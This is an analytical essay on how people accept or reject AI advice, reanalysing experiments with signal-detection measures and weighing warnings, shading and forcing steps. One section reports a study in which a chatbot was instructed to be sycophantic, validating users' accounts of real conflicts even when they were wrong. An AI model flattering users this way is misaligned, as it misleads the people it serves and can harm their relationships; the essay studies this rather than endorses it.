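With H at 0.34 and F at 0.20, d′ is about 0.4 and c is about +0.6. People could barely tell right advice from wrong, and were reluctant to accept either. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is a c of about −1.1, because the AI was right in 62% of the disagreements. Someone with that cut-off would accept 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would settle 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, which is hardly better than accepting everything.

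The same formula can be used to work out when people's caution would be justified. A c of +0.6 is the best choice if a false acceptance does about twice as much harm as a false rejection. That might be true of some diagnoses a dermatologist makes. It seems less plausible for deciding whether a beer review is positive, which was the task in one of the datasets.

The independent tie-breakers endorsed 71% of the AI's right answers and 53% of its wrong ones. They were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 0.5), so on these averages their advantage came almost entirely from endorsing the AI's answers more often (c of about −0.3). Berger and colleagues conclude that people with AI advice are too poor at telling good advice from bad and also use too little of it.

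These are approximations, because averaging over people who differ in how readily they accept answers makes them look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are. Suppose one person accepts 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and another accepts 50% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their average rates, 74% and 26%, give a d′ of only 1.3.

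The data have other weaknesses. In four of the ten datasets, nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, so Berger and colleagues compared groups with and without AI to infer how many people had changed their minds. In one of those four, the AI was unsure about 65% of the true news headlines, and the analysis counted "unsure" as wrong advice. Readers who sensibly ignored an "unsure" response therefore counted as having rejected a wrong answer.

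### People who ask the AI tend to take its answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found the opposite in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven short puzzles that each suggest an obvious but wrong answer. Many could open a ChatGPT chat beside the puzzle. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others, at random and with equal confidence.

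In the first experiment, people opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People with no AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to the AI raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong.

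If the AI is right with probability q, access helps when

25.2q > 14.3(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 36%. The paper's abstract rounds the loss up to 15 points, which would make it 38%. The AI in the experiment was right about half the time, so people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it. Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They add that deferring to a better source can be sensible, and here even a bad source improved the average result.

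It did so partly because people who followed a wrong answer would often have been wrong without it. The AI gave the same wrong answers that the puzzles tempt people to give on their own. If the whole 14-point fall came from puzzles on which people opened the chat, then on about 27% of those puzzles wrong advice made them miss an answer they would otherwise have got right, although they followed the advice on 80%. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the chat, so it is unknown which participants would have been wrong anyway.

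The rates for the first experiment give a d′ of about 0.6 and a cut-off, c, of about −1.1. Half of the AI's answers were right, so this cut-off is best if a false acceptance is half as bad as a false rejection. That would suit a person who would be right one time in three on her own, because accepting wrong advice hurts her only when she would otherwise have been right. The unaided group was right more often than that, so people who opened the chat were too lenient unless they opened it mainly on puzzles they would have got wrong.

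Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence, from 65% among those working alone to 77%. This 12-point increase was twice the increase in accuracy, and people who received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

#### Time limits and rewards

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they asked the AI, they followed 67% of its right answers and 72% of its wrong ones, so they showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People without the time limit did little better, following 80% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

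In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The last column shows how accurate the AI would need to be before having access to it would help, calculated as above.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c | AI accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.6 | −1.1 | 36% |
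| Third, no reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.3 | −1.0 | 31% |
| Third, with both | 92% | 58% | 1.2 | −0.8 | 53% |

People with rewards and feedback rejected twice as much wrong advice as people without them, and followed slightly more of the right advice. Like Ruth in the earlier example, they caught more errors without becoming more suspicious. They needed a more accurate AI because they were better at the puzzles themselves, solving 64% alone, compared with 42% for the other group. Shaw and Nave always gave rewards and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

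#### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best fallback is to give no answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline to answer when an AI can supply an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Such details rarely appear in written text, and the AI was almost always wrong about them.

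In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. The effect was much the same when the AI's answer appeared unasked. In the experiment that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

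Some participants in that experiment earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. With those payoffs, it makes sense to answer only when you are at least 50% sure. People with AI declined 2% of the questions and were right on 17%, so they lost about six cents per question. People without AI lost less than three cents per question, but they also answered more questions than they should have, since fewer than half of their answers were right.

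When the researchers reminded people of the money before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. They also asked the AI less often and gave more right answers. The reminders made people more careful, but not nearly careful enough for an AI this bad.

Someone who expects a chatbot to be right nine times out of ten, and doesn't realise that details from films are an exception, has good reason to answer instead of declining. Marcoccia and colleagues are therefore too quick to argue that this behaviour can't be called sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. The experiments show how badly people can do when an AI's accuracy drops on a particular kind of question and they don't notice, but not that people decline too rarely when the AI is usually right.

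### Experts at a quiz

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players who wanted to win formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI teammates. On one type of question, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers, explanations and confidence scores from two AIs before giving a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time, and someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have been right 78% of the time, still less often than the teams. When the teams could have corrected a mistake by taking a right AI answer, they failed to do so 3.9% of the time. When they started out right, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. The 1.7% includes questions on which the AIs agreed with the team, so it is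 not comparable with the 20% of wrong advice that people accepted in the datasets from Berger and colleagues.

Even after trying to answer first, these players took an AI's answer 96% of the time when they had no answer or were unsure of their own, which happened on about half of the questions. With practice, teams also got better at picking the right AI when the AIs disagreed, going from 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament.

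The teams did much worse when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, missing the right answer in 64.5% of those cases. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the figure covers only cases in which the team's answer was wrong. When a team and one AI reach the same answer separately, that answer may usually be right, and sticking to it would then be a good policy even though it sometimes fails.

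On another type of question, the AIs could answer without asking the team, and wrong answers lost points. A team could silence an AI for the rest of the game. Compared with a team that knew in advance how every question would go, real teams silenced their AI too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. When they acted too early, they were about ten questions early on average, in a 20-question game. The same players could therefore make both mistakes with different AIs, although some lateness is unavoidable because a team has to see an AI make mistakes before it has a reason to silence it.

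### When the AI accuses someone of lying

People may reject an AI's answer because they dislike what follows from accepting it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten statements, half of them lies, about events such as car accidents. Participants rated each statement on a slider between "lie" and "truth" after seeing a fictitious AI's rating on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for half of the participants and 54% accurate for the rest.

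People moved the AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards truth on a 100-point scale, but moved its "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards lying. They adjusted "lie" verdicts more when the AI was more confident. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and hesitate to accuse them.

The effect of confidence may partly come from using sliders. Suppose a person's own impression of two statements is 60, where 100 means certainly true, and she always answers halfway between that and the AI's rating. If the AI rates one 40, she answers 50, which is 10 points from its rating. If it rates the other 4, she answers 32, which is 28 points away. She gives the AI the same weight both times, and she still judges the second statement to be a lie.

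People still made the accurate AI's judgements worse. Loconte and colleagues measured this with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen lie. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, and the people using it scored 0.76. Reluctance to accuse cannot explain the whole drop. If everyone had moved every rating the same distance towards truth, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the score would still have been 0.90. People must also have mixed in their own, less accurate judgements. Earlier research has found that people without help detect lies only about as well as chance, and in this study those who thought they could outdo the AI changed its ratings the most.

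### Cut-offs that move too little

Research on simpler machines found a related pattern long before chatbots. In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin described people who use an automatic alarm or diagnostic aid as shifting their cut-off, so that they need less evidence to give the same answer as the aid. Later studies found that people do this, but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested the idea on people judging numerical readings. Their behaviour was best described as a mixture of shifting their cut-off too little on some trials and simply doing what the aid said on others, so the same person can trust an aid both too little and too much within one session.

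People lose more by underusing an aid when the aid is more accurate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, people worked with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They relied too little on all three, but they still did nearly as well as possible with the 60% aid because it deserved so little weight. With the better aids, they wasted far more of the available help.

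The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues show how large this effect could be. People who accept 34% of right advice and reject 80% of wrong advice would settle 57% of disagreements correctly if the AI were right in half of them, compared with 50% if they always accepted its answer. If the AI were right in 80% of the disagreements, they would settle only 43% correctly, compared with 80% if they always accepted its answer.

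Strong incentives don't reliably fix the problem. Kantner and colleagues warned students after each serious error in one version of their memory experiment, and made such errors cost them money in another, but the students still moved their cut-offs too little. Zheng and colleagues found a different problem, that participants said they were at least 75% sure on much weaker evidence than that level of confidence requires. The median cut-off was about 0.7, when it should have been about 2. A reviewer who waits until she feels 75% sure may therefore accept too much, even if 75% is the right threshold.

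### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Did people answer before seeing advice? | Share of AI answers that were wrong | What people mostly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | In six of ten datasets | 23% | Rejected right advice |
| Gor and colleagues | Yes | 41% | Chose well, with slightly more missed help than bad advice taken |
| Loconte and colleagues | No | 11% or 46% | Moved away from accusations |
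| Shaw and Nave | No | About 50% | Accepted wrong advice |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | No | Nearly all | Accepted wrong advice |

Answering first seems to encourage people to keep their answer. The freelancers in Almog's experiment also answered first, and they switched less often than they should have. If people move too little from whichever answer they start with, they will under-use good advice after answering for themselves and keep bad advice too often when they start from the AI's answer.

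That explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence for it is weak. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested, in an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Some people saw the AI's prediction at once and others only after making their own, and the two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues object that the best achievable score differed between the groups, so similar accuracy doesn't prove that the order had no effect. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people saw the AI's rating first and still moved away from it.

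Part of the difference between studies comes from who asks for help. Shaw and Nave's rates cover only puzzles on which people chose to open the chat, and people who already had a firm answer had less reason to open it. Most people in the datasets from Berger and colleagues got advice whether they wanted it or not.

Expertise has no simple effect. The quiz players did very well, but they also chose their AI teammates, worked in groups and saw how often each AI was wrong. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between good and poor performers in how well they told good advice from bad or how readily they accepted advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, and people who trusted AI more followed it more often.

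The experimenter's choice of how often the AI is wrong can alone determine whether a study finds that people accept too much or too little. Suppose people accept 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, no matter how often the AI is wrong. The table shows their mistakes on 1,000 answers and the cost ratio, r, for which their cut-off would be best.

| AI answers that are right | False acceptances | False rejections | Cut-off is best if r is |
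|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 399 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80 | 66 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 8 | 72 | 49 |

The people in the table behave the same way in every row, yet the first row looks like serious over-reliance, while in the last row most of the mistakes are rejections of right answers. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same behavior would be too strict for a quiz but too lenient for a legal brief. Real people might adjust to a better or worse AI, but an experiment with only one error rate cannot show whether they would.

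An acceptance rate alone cannot show that anyone is making a mistake. Suppose two reviewers each accept 900 answers from a batch of 1,000 in which 900 are right. One might accept exactly the right ones, while the other accepts at random and so, on average, accepts 90 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones. To tell the reviewers apart, a manager needs to know both the share of right answers each one accepts (H) and the share of wrong answers each one accepts (F).

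## When does more skepticism make decisions worse?

Companies and regulators who worry about over-reliance often try to make people warier of AI answers. They warn that the chatbot can make mistakes, highlight doubtful words, or withhold the advice until people have thought about the question alone. These measures can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Omar, the reviewer who grew more suspicious, caught 34 more errors but also rejected 306 more right answers.

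Suppose an intervention lowers F by ΔF and H by ΔH. A share 1 − π of the answers are wrong, so the intervention prevents (1 − π)ΔF false acceptances per answer, each of which would have cost C_A. It also causes πΔH extra false rejections, each of which costs C_R. It helps only when

(1 − π)·C_A·ΔF > π·C_R·ΔH

Dividing by C_R and solving for π gives the base rate below which the intervention helps:

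π < rΔF / (rΔF + ΔH)

Omar's new suspicion lowered his rate of accepting wrong answers (F) and his rate of accepting right ones (H) by 34 percentage points each. If accepting a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as rejecting a right one (r = 9), this change improves his decisions only while fewer than 90% of the answers are right. An intervention that lowers F without lowering H helps whatever share of the answers is right.

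The same intervention to make people more skeptical can help with a weak model and do harm with a strong one, even if people react to it in exactly the same way. It can help only when the model's answer is wrong, and a better model gives people fewer wrong answers to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

The acceptance threshold, p*, gives the same result. If the intervention makes people reject answers they would otherwise have accepted, and 76% of those answers are right, rejecting them makes decisions worse for someone with an r of 1, whose threshold is 50%. It makes decisions better for someone with an r of 5, whose threshold is 83%.

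Many interventions also take time. A pop-up that delays people by five seconds on each of 1,000 answers uses 83 minutes, even if it prevents no mistakes. That time counts on the right-hand side of the test, along with the extra false rejections.

### Three interventions on the same questions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both rates for three interventions. They gave each of 400 online workers two hard, five-option reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The workers answered alone, saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong by design.

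One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with red or pink shading on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth read an argument for the AI's answer that never named the answer, so they had to work out which option it supported. The table counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns show how often the AI can be right in these cases before the intervention starts to do harm.

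| | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | d′ | c | Limit at r = 1 | Limit at r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 | | |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 | None | None |
| Shaded words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | +0.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | +0.1 | 70% | 92% |

The shading mostly made people stricter about accepting advice and hardly changed how well they told right advice from wrong (d′). It cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally bad, the shading makes decisions worse when the AI is right in more than 56% of disagreements. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, so shading with these effects would have made those decisions slightly worse.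 The next table applies the same two changes to 1,000 disagreements.

| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected | Net gain at r = 1 | Net gain at r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 70 | +20 | +380 |
| 80% | 36 | 112 | −76 | +68 |
| 95% | 9 | 133 | −124 | −88 |

An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong covers only the top row, where the shading looks useful at either cost ratio. The bottom row may apply to someone using a much better AI.

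The reminder to verify worked better. People who saw it accepted less wrong advice and more correct advice, so based on these figures, it helps no matter how accurate the AI is or how serious the mistakes are.

These limits are all point estimates from a small amount of data. The falls in F were significant for the shaded words (p = .01) and the unnamed answer (p = .002), but the falls in H were not (p = .1 and .2). For the reminder, the fall in F was borderline (p = .05) and the rise in H was not significant (p = .2), though the ratio of H to F rose significantly (p = .04). Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons across their two tasks and, following their registered plan, did not correct for multiple comparisons. In each group, correct advice contradicted a participant's first answer fewer than about 90 times. By a rough calculation, the shading may have lowered H by anywhere from 0 to about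 30 points, so the true limit for shading could be far from 56%.

The limits may also be too generous, because Bo and colleagues count every switch to a wrong answer as over-reliance. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many people who followed wrong advice swapped one wrong answer for another and lost no marks. If only marks matter, and about two in five switches to a wrong answer gave up a right one, then r is 0.4. The shading would then do harm once the AI was right in about a third of disagreements. Bo and colleagues defend their count by arguing that people learn more when they rely on themselves. Learning is a reasonable goal, but it is different from getting the question right.

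#### The same interventions on another task

The interventions had different effects when the workers estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. When the AI explained its method but left out the final number, people had to do the last calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Both changes were significant. If missing helpful advice is as bad as following harmful advice, this intervention does more harm than good once the AI's number is the better one in more than 54% of disagreements. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first estimate.

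The reminder to verify helped on reasoning questions but not here. It either left H unchanged or lowered it, depending on how far a person had to move toward the AI's answer to count as relying on it. A company that had tested the reminder only on reasoning questions would have expected too much of it elsewhere.

The shading may have done poorly because it reflected the probability of individual words rather than the model's confidence in its answer. A word can have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the answer is high, and people did not know that the colours showed word probabilities. They rated the shaded advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain advice. On the reasoning questions, their confidence rose more after bad decisions about the advice than after good ones.

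### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they continue, such as answering a question themselves before they see the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way. Zana Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of it with AI advice in 2021. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong followed fewer bad suggestions than people who saw ordinary explanations. The most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating.

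Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried forcing with a much more accurate AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. A face-recognition model was right on 92.5% of the pairs, or about 12 right answers for every wrong one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an intervention would have to take more than 12 points off F for every point it took off H to improve decisions.

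In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs of photographs and had to ask for it on the other half. They asked 27% of the time. When they did, they followed the answer more readily than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they made fewer mistakes on pairs the AI got wrong and more on pairs it got right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

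In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it for 13% of pairs, more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so their doubts had some basis. But after seeing the score they followed the AI less and did worse on the pairs it had right, and again there was no overall gain.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched in 44% of those cases. Kokje and colleagues sum up their work by saying that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance at the cost of under-reliance. That fits how people treated the contradictions they saw, but the totals for this experiment point the other way:

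| | Right AI answers accepted (H) | Wrong AI answers accepted (F) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once | 94% | 28% | 92.3% |
| Advice shown only after a contradiction | 96% | 38% | 93.2% |

"Accepted" here includes agreeing with the AI without having seen its answer. This happened in two-thirds of the cases where people accepted a wrong answer under the delayed arrangement. Their own first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so nothing appeared on the screen and they moved on. A study that counts only disagreements would miss these errors, but a border officer who made one would still have let the wrong person through or stopped the right one.

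On these figures, delayed advice is better only if following a wrong AI answer is less than about 2.2 times as bad as overruling a right one. Kokje and colleagues suggest that delay may suit high-risk work such as passport control, but the ratio there is probably high, so this experiment does not support that advice. However, the difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and each person saw only three wrong AI answers under each arrangement. A passport office would also need separate figures for "match" and "no match", since admitting an impostor is much worse than delaying a traveller.

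#### Questions about a plan

Some ways of forcing people to think don't delay the advice. Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error. After reading the plan and draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted error or, in the tasks without one, wrongly rejected sound work.

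People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who imagined a failed step missed the most. That was the only significant difference in over-reliance. Neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", so the study doesn't show that either exercise is better than doing nothing. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" suggests a stronger result. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work.

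A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses the accuracy ranking, putting the assumptions group last. It also reverses which tasks were harder. Most likely, someone coded right and wrong answers backwards, but a reader can't be certain without the data.

Participants thought imagining a failed step was the more helpful exercise, but those who did it missed the most errors. A company that chose between the two exercises by asking its users would probably have picked the worse one.

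### What a warning can change

A general warning takes much less effort than any of this, but it appears equally often on right and wrong answers. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it gives no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. It can still help someone who has the base rate wrong, though it adds nothing for someone who already knows it. A person who thinks an AI is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, should become stricter about accepting its answers on learning that it makes mistakes.

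Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested an instruction to stay skeptical in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted either invented shapes into two types or pictures into real and AI-made. They first worked alone, then had answers from a supposed AI in a later session. Before that session, everyone read that the AI was very good but made some errors. Half also read that human intuition is a useful guide to those errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

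The cautioned group's final answers agreed with 85.1% of the AI's right answers and 44.2% of its wrong ones, compared with 85.9% and 46.0% for the other group. Peters and Scharlau found strong statistical evidence that the instruction made no difference to these rates. Even if these small differences were real, the instruction would have caused more errors than it prevented. The AI was right about 80% of the time, so on 1,000 answers the instruction would have caused about six false rejections and prevented about four false acceptances.

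One small effect did stand out: right advice improved the cautioned group's sorting by 1.4 on the d′ scale, compared with 1.5 for the other group. Here d′ measures how well people sorted the images, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Wrong advice seemed to hurt the cautioned group slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance.

The AI's accuracy also fell during the session, from 90% to 75%, 60% and then 45%, before returning to 90%. Both groups' sorting got worse by about the same amount, even though caution should have helped most when the AI was least accurate. People noticed the decline and reported less trust and more distrust. These opinions had not recovered by the end, but people went back to doing as well with the AI's advice as they had before the decline.

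#### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes *skepticism*, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from *verification*, which is checking it, and *reliance*, which is letting it affect a decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but it lists only two as examining skepticism and six as examining verification. So when a warning about AI errors fails, researchers often can't tell whether people didn't believe the warning, didn't check the answer, or checked it badly.

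General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results in the review. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. A standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much of its advice they took. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, drawing people's attention to the source of information made them more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims that an AI had written.

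Whether a warning helps depends partly on what people do with the answers they doubt. Suppose a warning makes a woman doubt 20% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, all of which she would otherwise have accepted. If she rejects every answer she doubts, H falls by 20 points and F by 30. The warning then does harm when the AI is right more than 60% of the time, assuming that rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one. If she instead checks the answers she doubts, and accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, H falls by only 2 points and F by 27. The warning then helps as long as the AI is right less than about 93% of the time, not counting the time she spends checking.

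So a warning is more likely to help where people can easily check the answer. Workers in the study by Bo and colleagues were instructed not to use outside sources, so they could only reread the question and the argument. That may be enough for an LSAT question, which includes everything needed to answer it. But nobody can count the hidden beans in a photograph of a jar, which may be why the reminder helped less with the estimates.

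#### Labels for flattery

The largest experiment on warnings here concerns *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The banner said that the chatbot was an AI, that it might validate them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

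The plain AI label, the focus of recent legislative proposals, had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but didn't reliably make them less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the AI without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

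The gap between opinion and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The stronger labels significantly lowered ratings of objectivity, by 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.08 or 0.09, but this was not significant. Before the study, the researchers had decided that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For three of the four comparisons between a stronger label and no label, the data can't rule out a benefit of that size. The fair conclusion is that any benefit was small. The experiment also has no right answers to accept or reject, so nobody can calculate H and F from it.

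Even a label that works at first may stop working. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. A warning that people ignore completely changes neither H nor F.

### What happened with fake news

Misinformation researchers have already met this problem. In a 2024 paper, Hoes and colleagues tested common remedies, such as fact-checks and media literacy tips, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The remedies made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones. In 2023, Guay and colleagues had argued that researchers should test any such remedy on both true and false news, because a drop in belief measured only on false news could simply mean that people had become more cynical.

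The effect of skepticism also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of stories that are true. Suppose 95% of the stories someone reads are true, and a campaign lowers belief in false stories by 10 points and in true stories by 1 point. Out of 1,000 stories, this person will believe five fewer false ones and doubt nine or ten more true ones. Pfänder and Altay's 2025 analysis of pooled experiments on how people judge news found that people were already somewhat better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. People who already lean toward doubt have less to gain from becoming more suspicious in general.

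A fact-checker's label is attached to a particular story, usually a false one, so it has a high likelihood ratio and can lower F with little effect on H. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that such labels reduce belief in false content. A note at the bottom of every chatbot reply appears on correct and incorrect answers alike, so it does little to help readers tell them apart.

### When more suspicion is worth it

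More skepticism can still improve some decisions. If accepting a wrong answer is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, extra skepticism with the effects that Bo and colleagues measured would help unless the AI was right in more than 99% of disagreements. A hospital or a law firm might reasonably tolerate rejecting many more right answers if it has a usable fallback. But when answers are easy to check, requiring people to check them is better than a warning that leads people to reject more of them.

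People may also need to keep thinking for themselves to stay able to notice errors. Suppose a reviewer has an r of 9 and checks an AI that is right 95% of the time. With a d′ of 2 and the best cut-off, her mistakes on 1,000 answers add up to about 200 units of loss. If she stops practising and her d′ falls to 1, the total rises to about 370. A forcing step that preserved her skill would prevent up to 170 units of loss per 1,000 answers, even if it didn't improve her decisions today. That benefit is hypothetical, because none of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether forcing preserves skill. The median session in the study by Bo and colleagues lasted less than ten minutes.

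Suspicion could also work as insurance against an AI that gets worse without anyone noticing. In the table for the shaded words, with an r of 5, the shading loses 88 units per 1,000 disagreements when the AI is right in 95% of them and saves 380 when it is right in half. Constant shading is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is that unreliable at least 19% of the time, and a week-long failure once a year takes up only about 2%. Regular audits would be a better defence, with the shading switched on when an audit finds a problem. The results from Peters and Scharlau are another reason to doubt that suspicion works as insurance, since their instruction gave hardly any protection when the AI did get worse.

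The best argument for warnings is that some may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as make them more cautious. The reminder to verify seems to have done this on the LSAT questions. Bo and colleagues also cite an earlier classroom study in which a similar disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. If a warning makes people reread the answer or look something up, it can do so without making them reject many right answers. Trying a warning costs a company little, but the company can't assume the warning has this effect without measuring H as well as F.

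### How to test an intervention

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can make people's final decisions more accurate without making people any better at noticing the AI's errors. Accuracy can rise simply because people follow a good AI more often. The usual test of an intervention, whether final decisions become more accurate, is therefore not enough. Two interventions can look equally effective on that test even though one makes people overrule the AI more often and the other makes them overrule it less.

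Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. A company tries one design that is friendlier and makes people trust the AI more, and another that helps them spot its errors.

| | H | F | Right decisions | Cost of mistakes at r = 5 | Right decisions if the AI is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 75% | 50% | 700 | 700 | 625 |
| More trusting | 90% | 70% | 780 | 780 | 600 |
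| Better at seeing errors | 80% | 30% | 780 | 460 | 750 |

Both new designs raise accuracy from 70% to 78%. But the more trusting design is worse than the original if a false acceptance is five times as bad as a false rejection, or if the AI becomes less accurate. The company would see the difference immediately if it recorded H and F separately.

Counting only caught errors is no better, because it made Omar look as good as Ruth. The writing study and the experiments by Peters and Scharlau both showed that ratings of trust or helpfulness can't replace either rate.

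A fair test assigns people at random to use the AI with or without the intervention, and includes enough right and wrong answers to measure both rates. If the real AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that means planting errors, so the mix in the test will differ from the mix at work. The company then has to put the real base rate back in. The cost of mistakes per answer is

π(1 − H)C_R + (1 − π)F·C_A

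It should calculate this for each group, using π and the costs that apply where people will use the system, and add the cost of any extra time. The design with the lower total is better.

The experimenter also has to decide which answers to count. If H and F cover only disagreements, as in the study by Bo and colleagues, then π must be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Using the AI's overall accuracy instead would usually overstate π and make the intervention look worse than it is. If the intervention changes what people see when they already agree with the AI, as in the third face-matching experiment, the experimenter has to count all the answers.

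#### Scoring people who check answers

The same formula can score a training course. Suppose trainees review equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but at work 95% of answers are right and accepting a wrong one is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one (r = 9). Trainees should then lose 0.95 of a mark for each right answer they reject and 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 of a mark for each wrong answer they accept. Rejecting a right answer loses about twice as many marks because right answers are so much more common at work. If r were 99, accepting a wrong answer should lose about five times as many marks as rejecting a right one.

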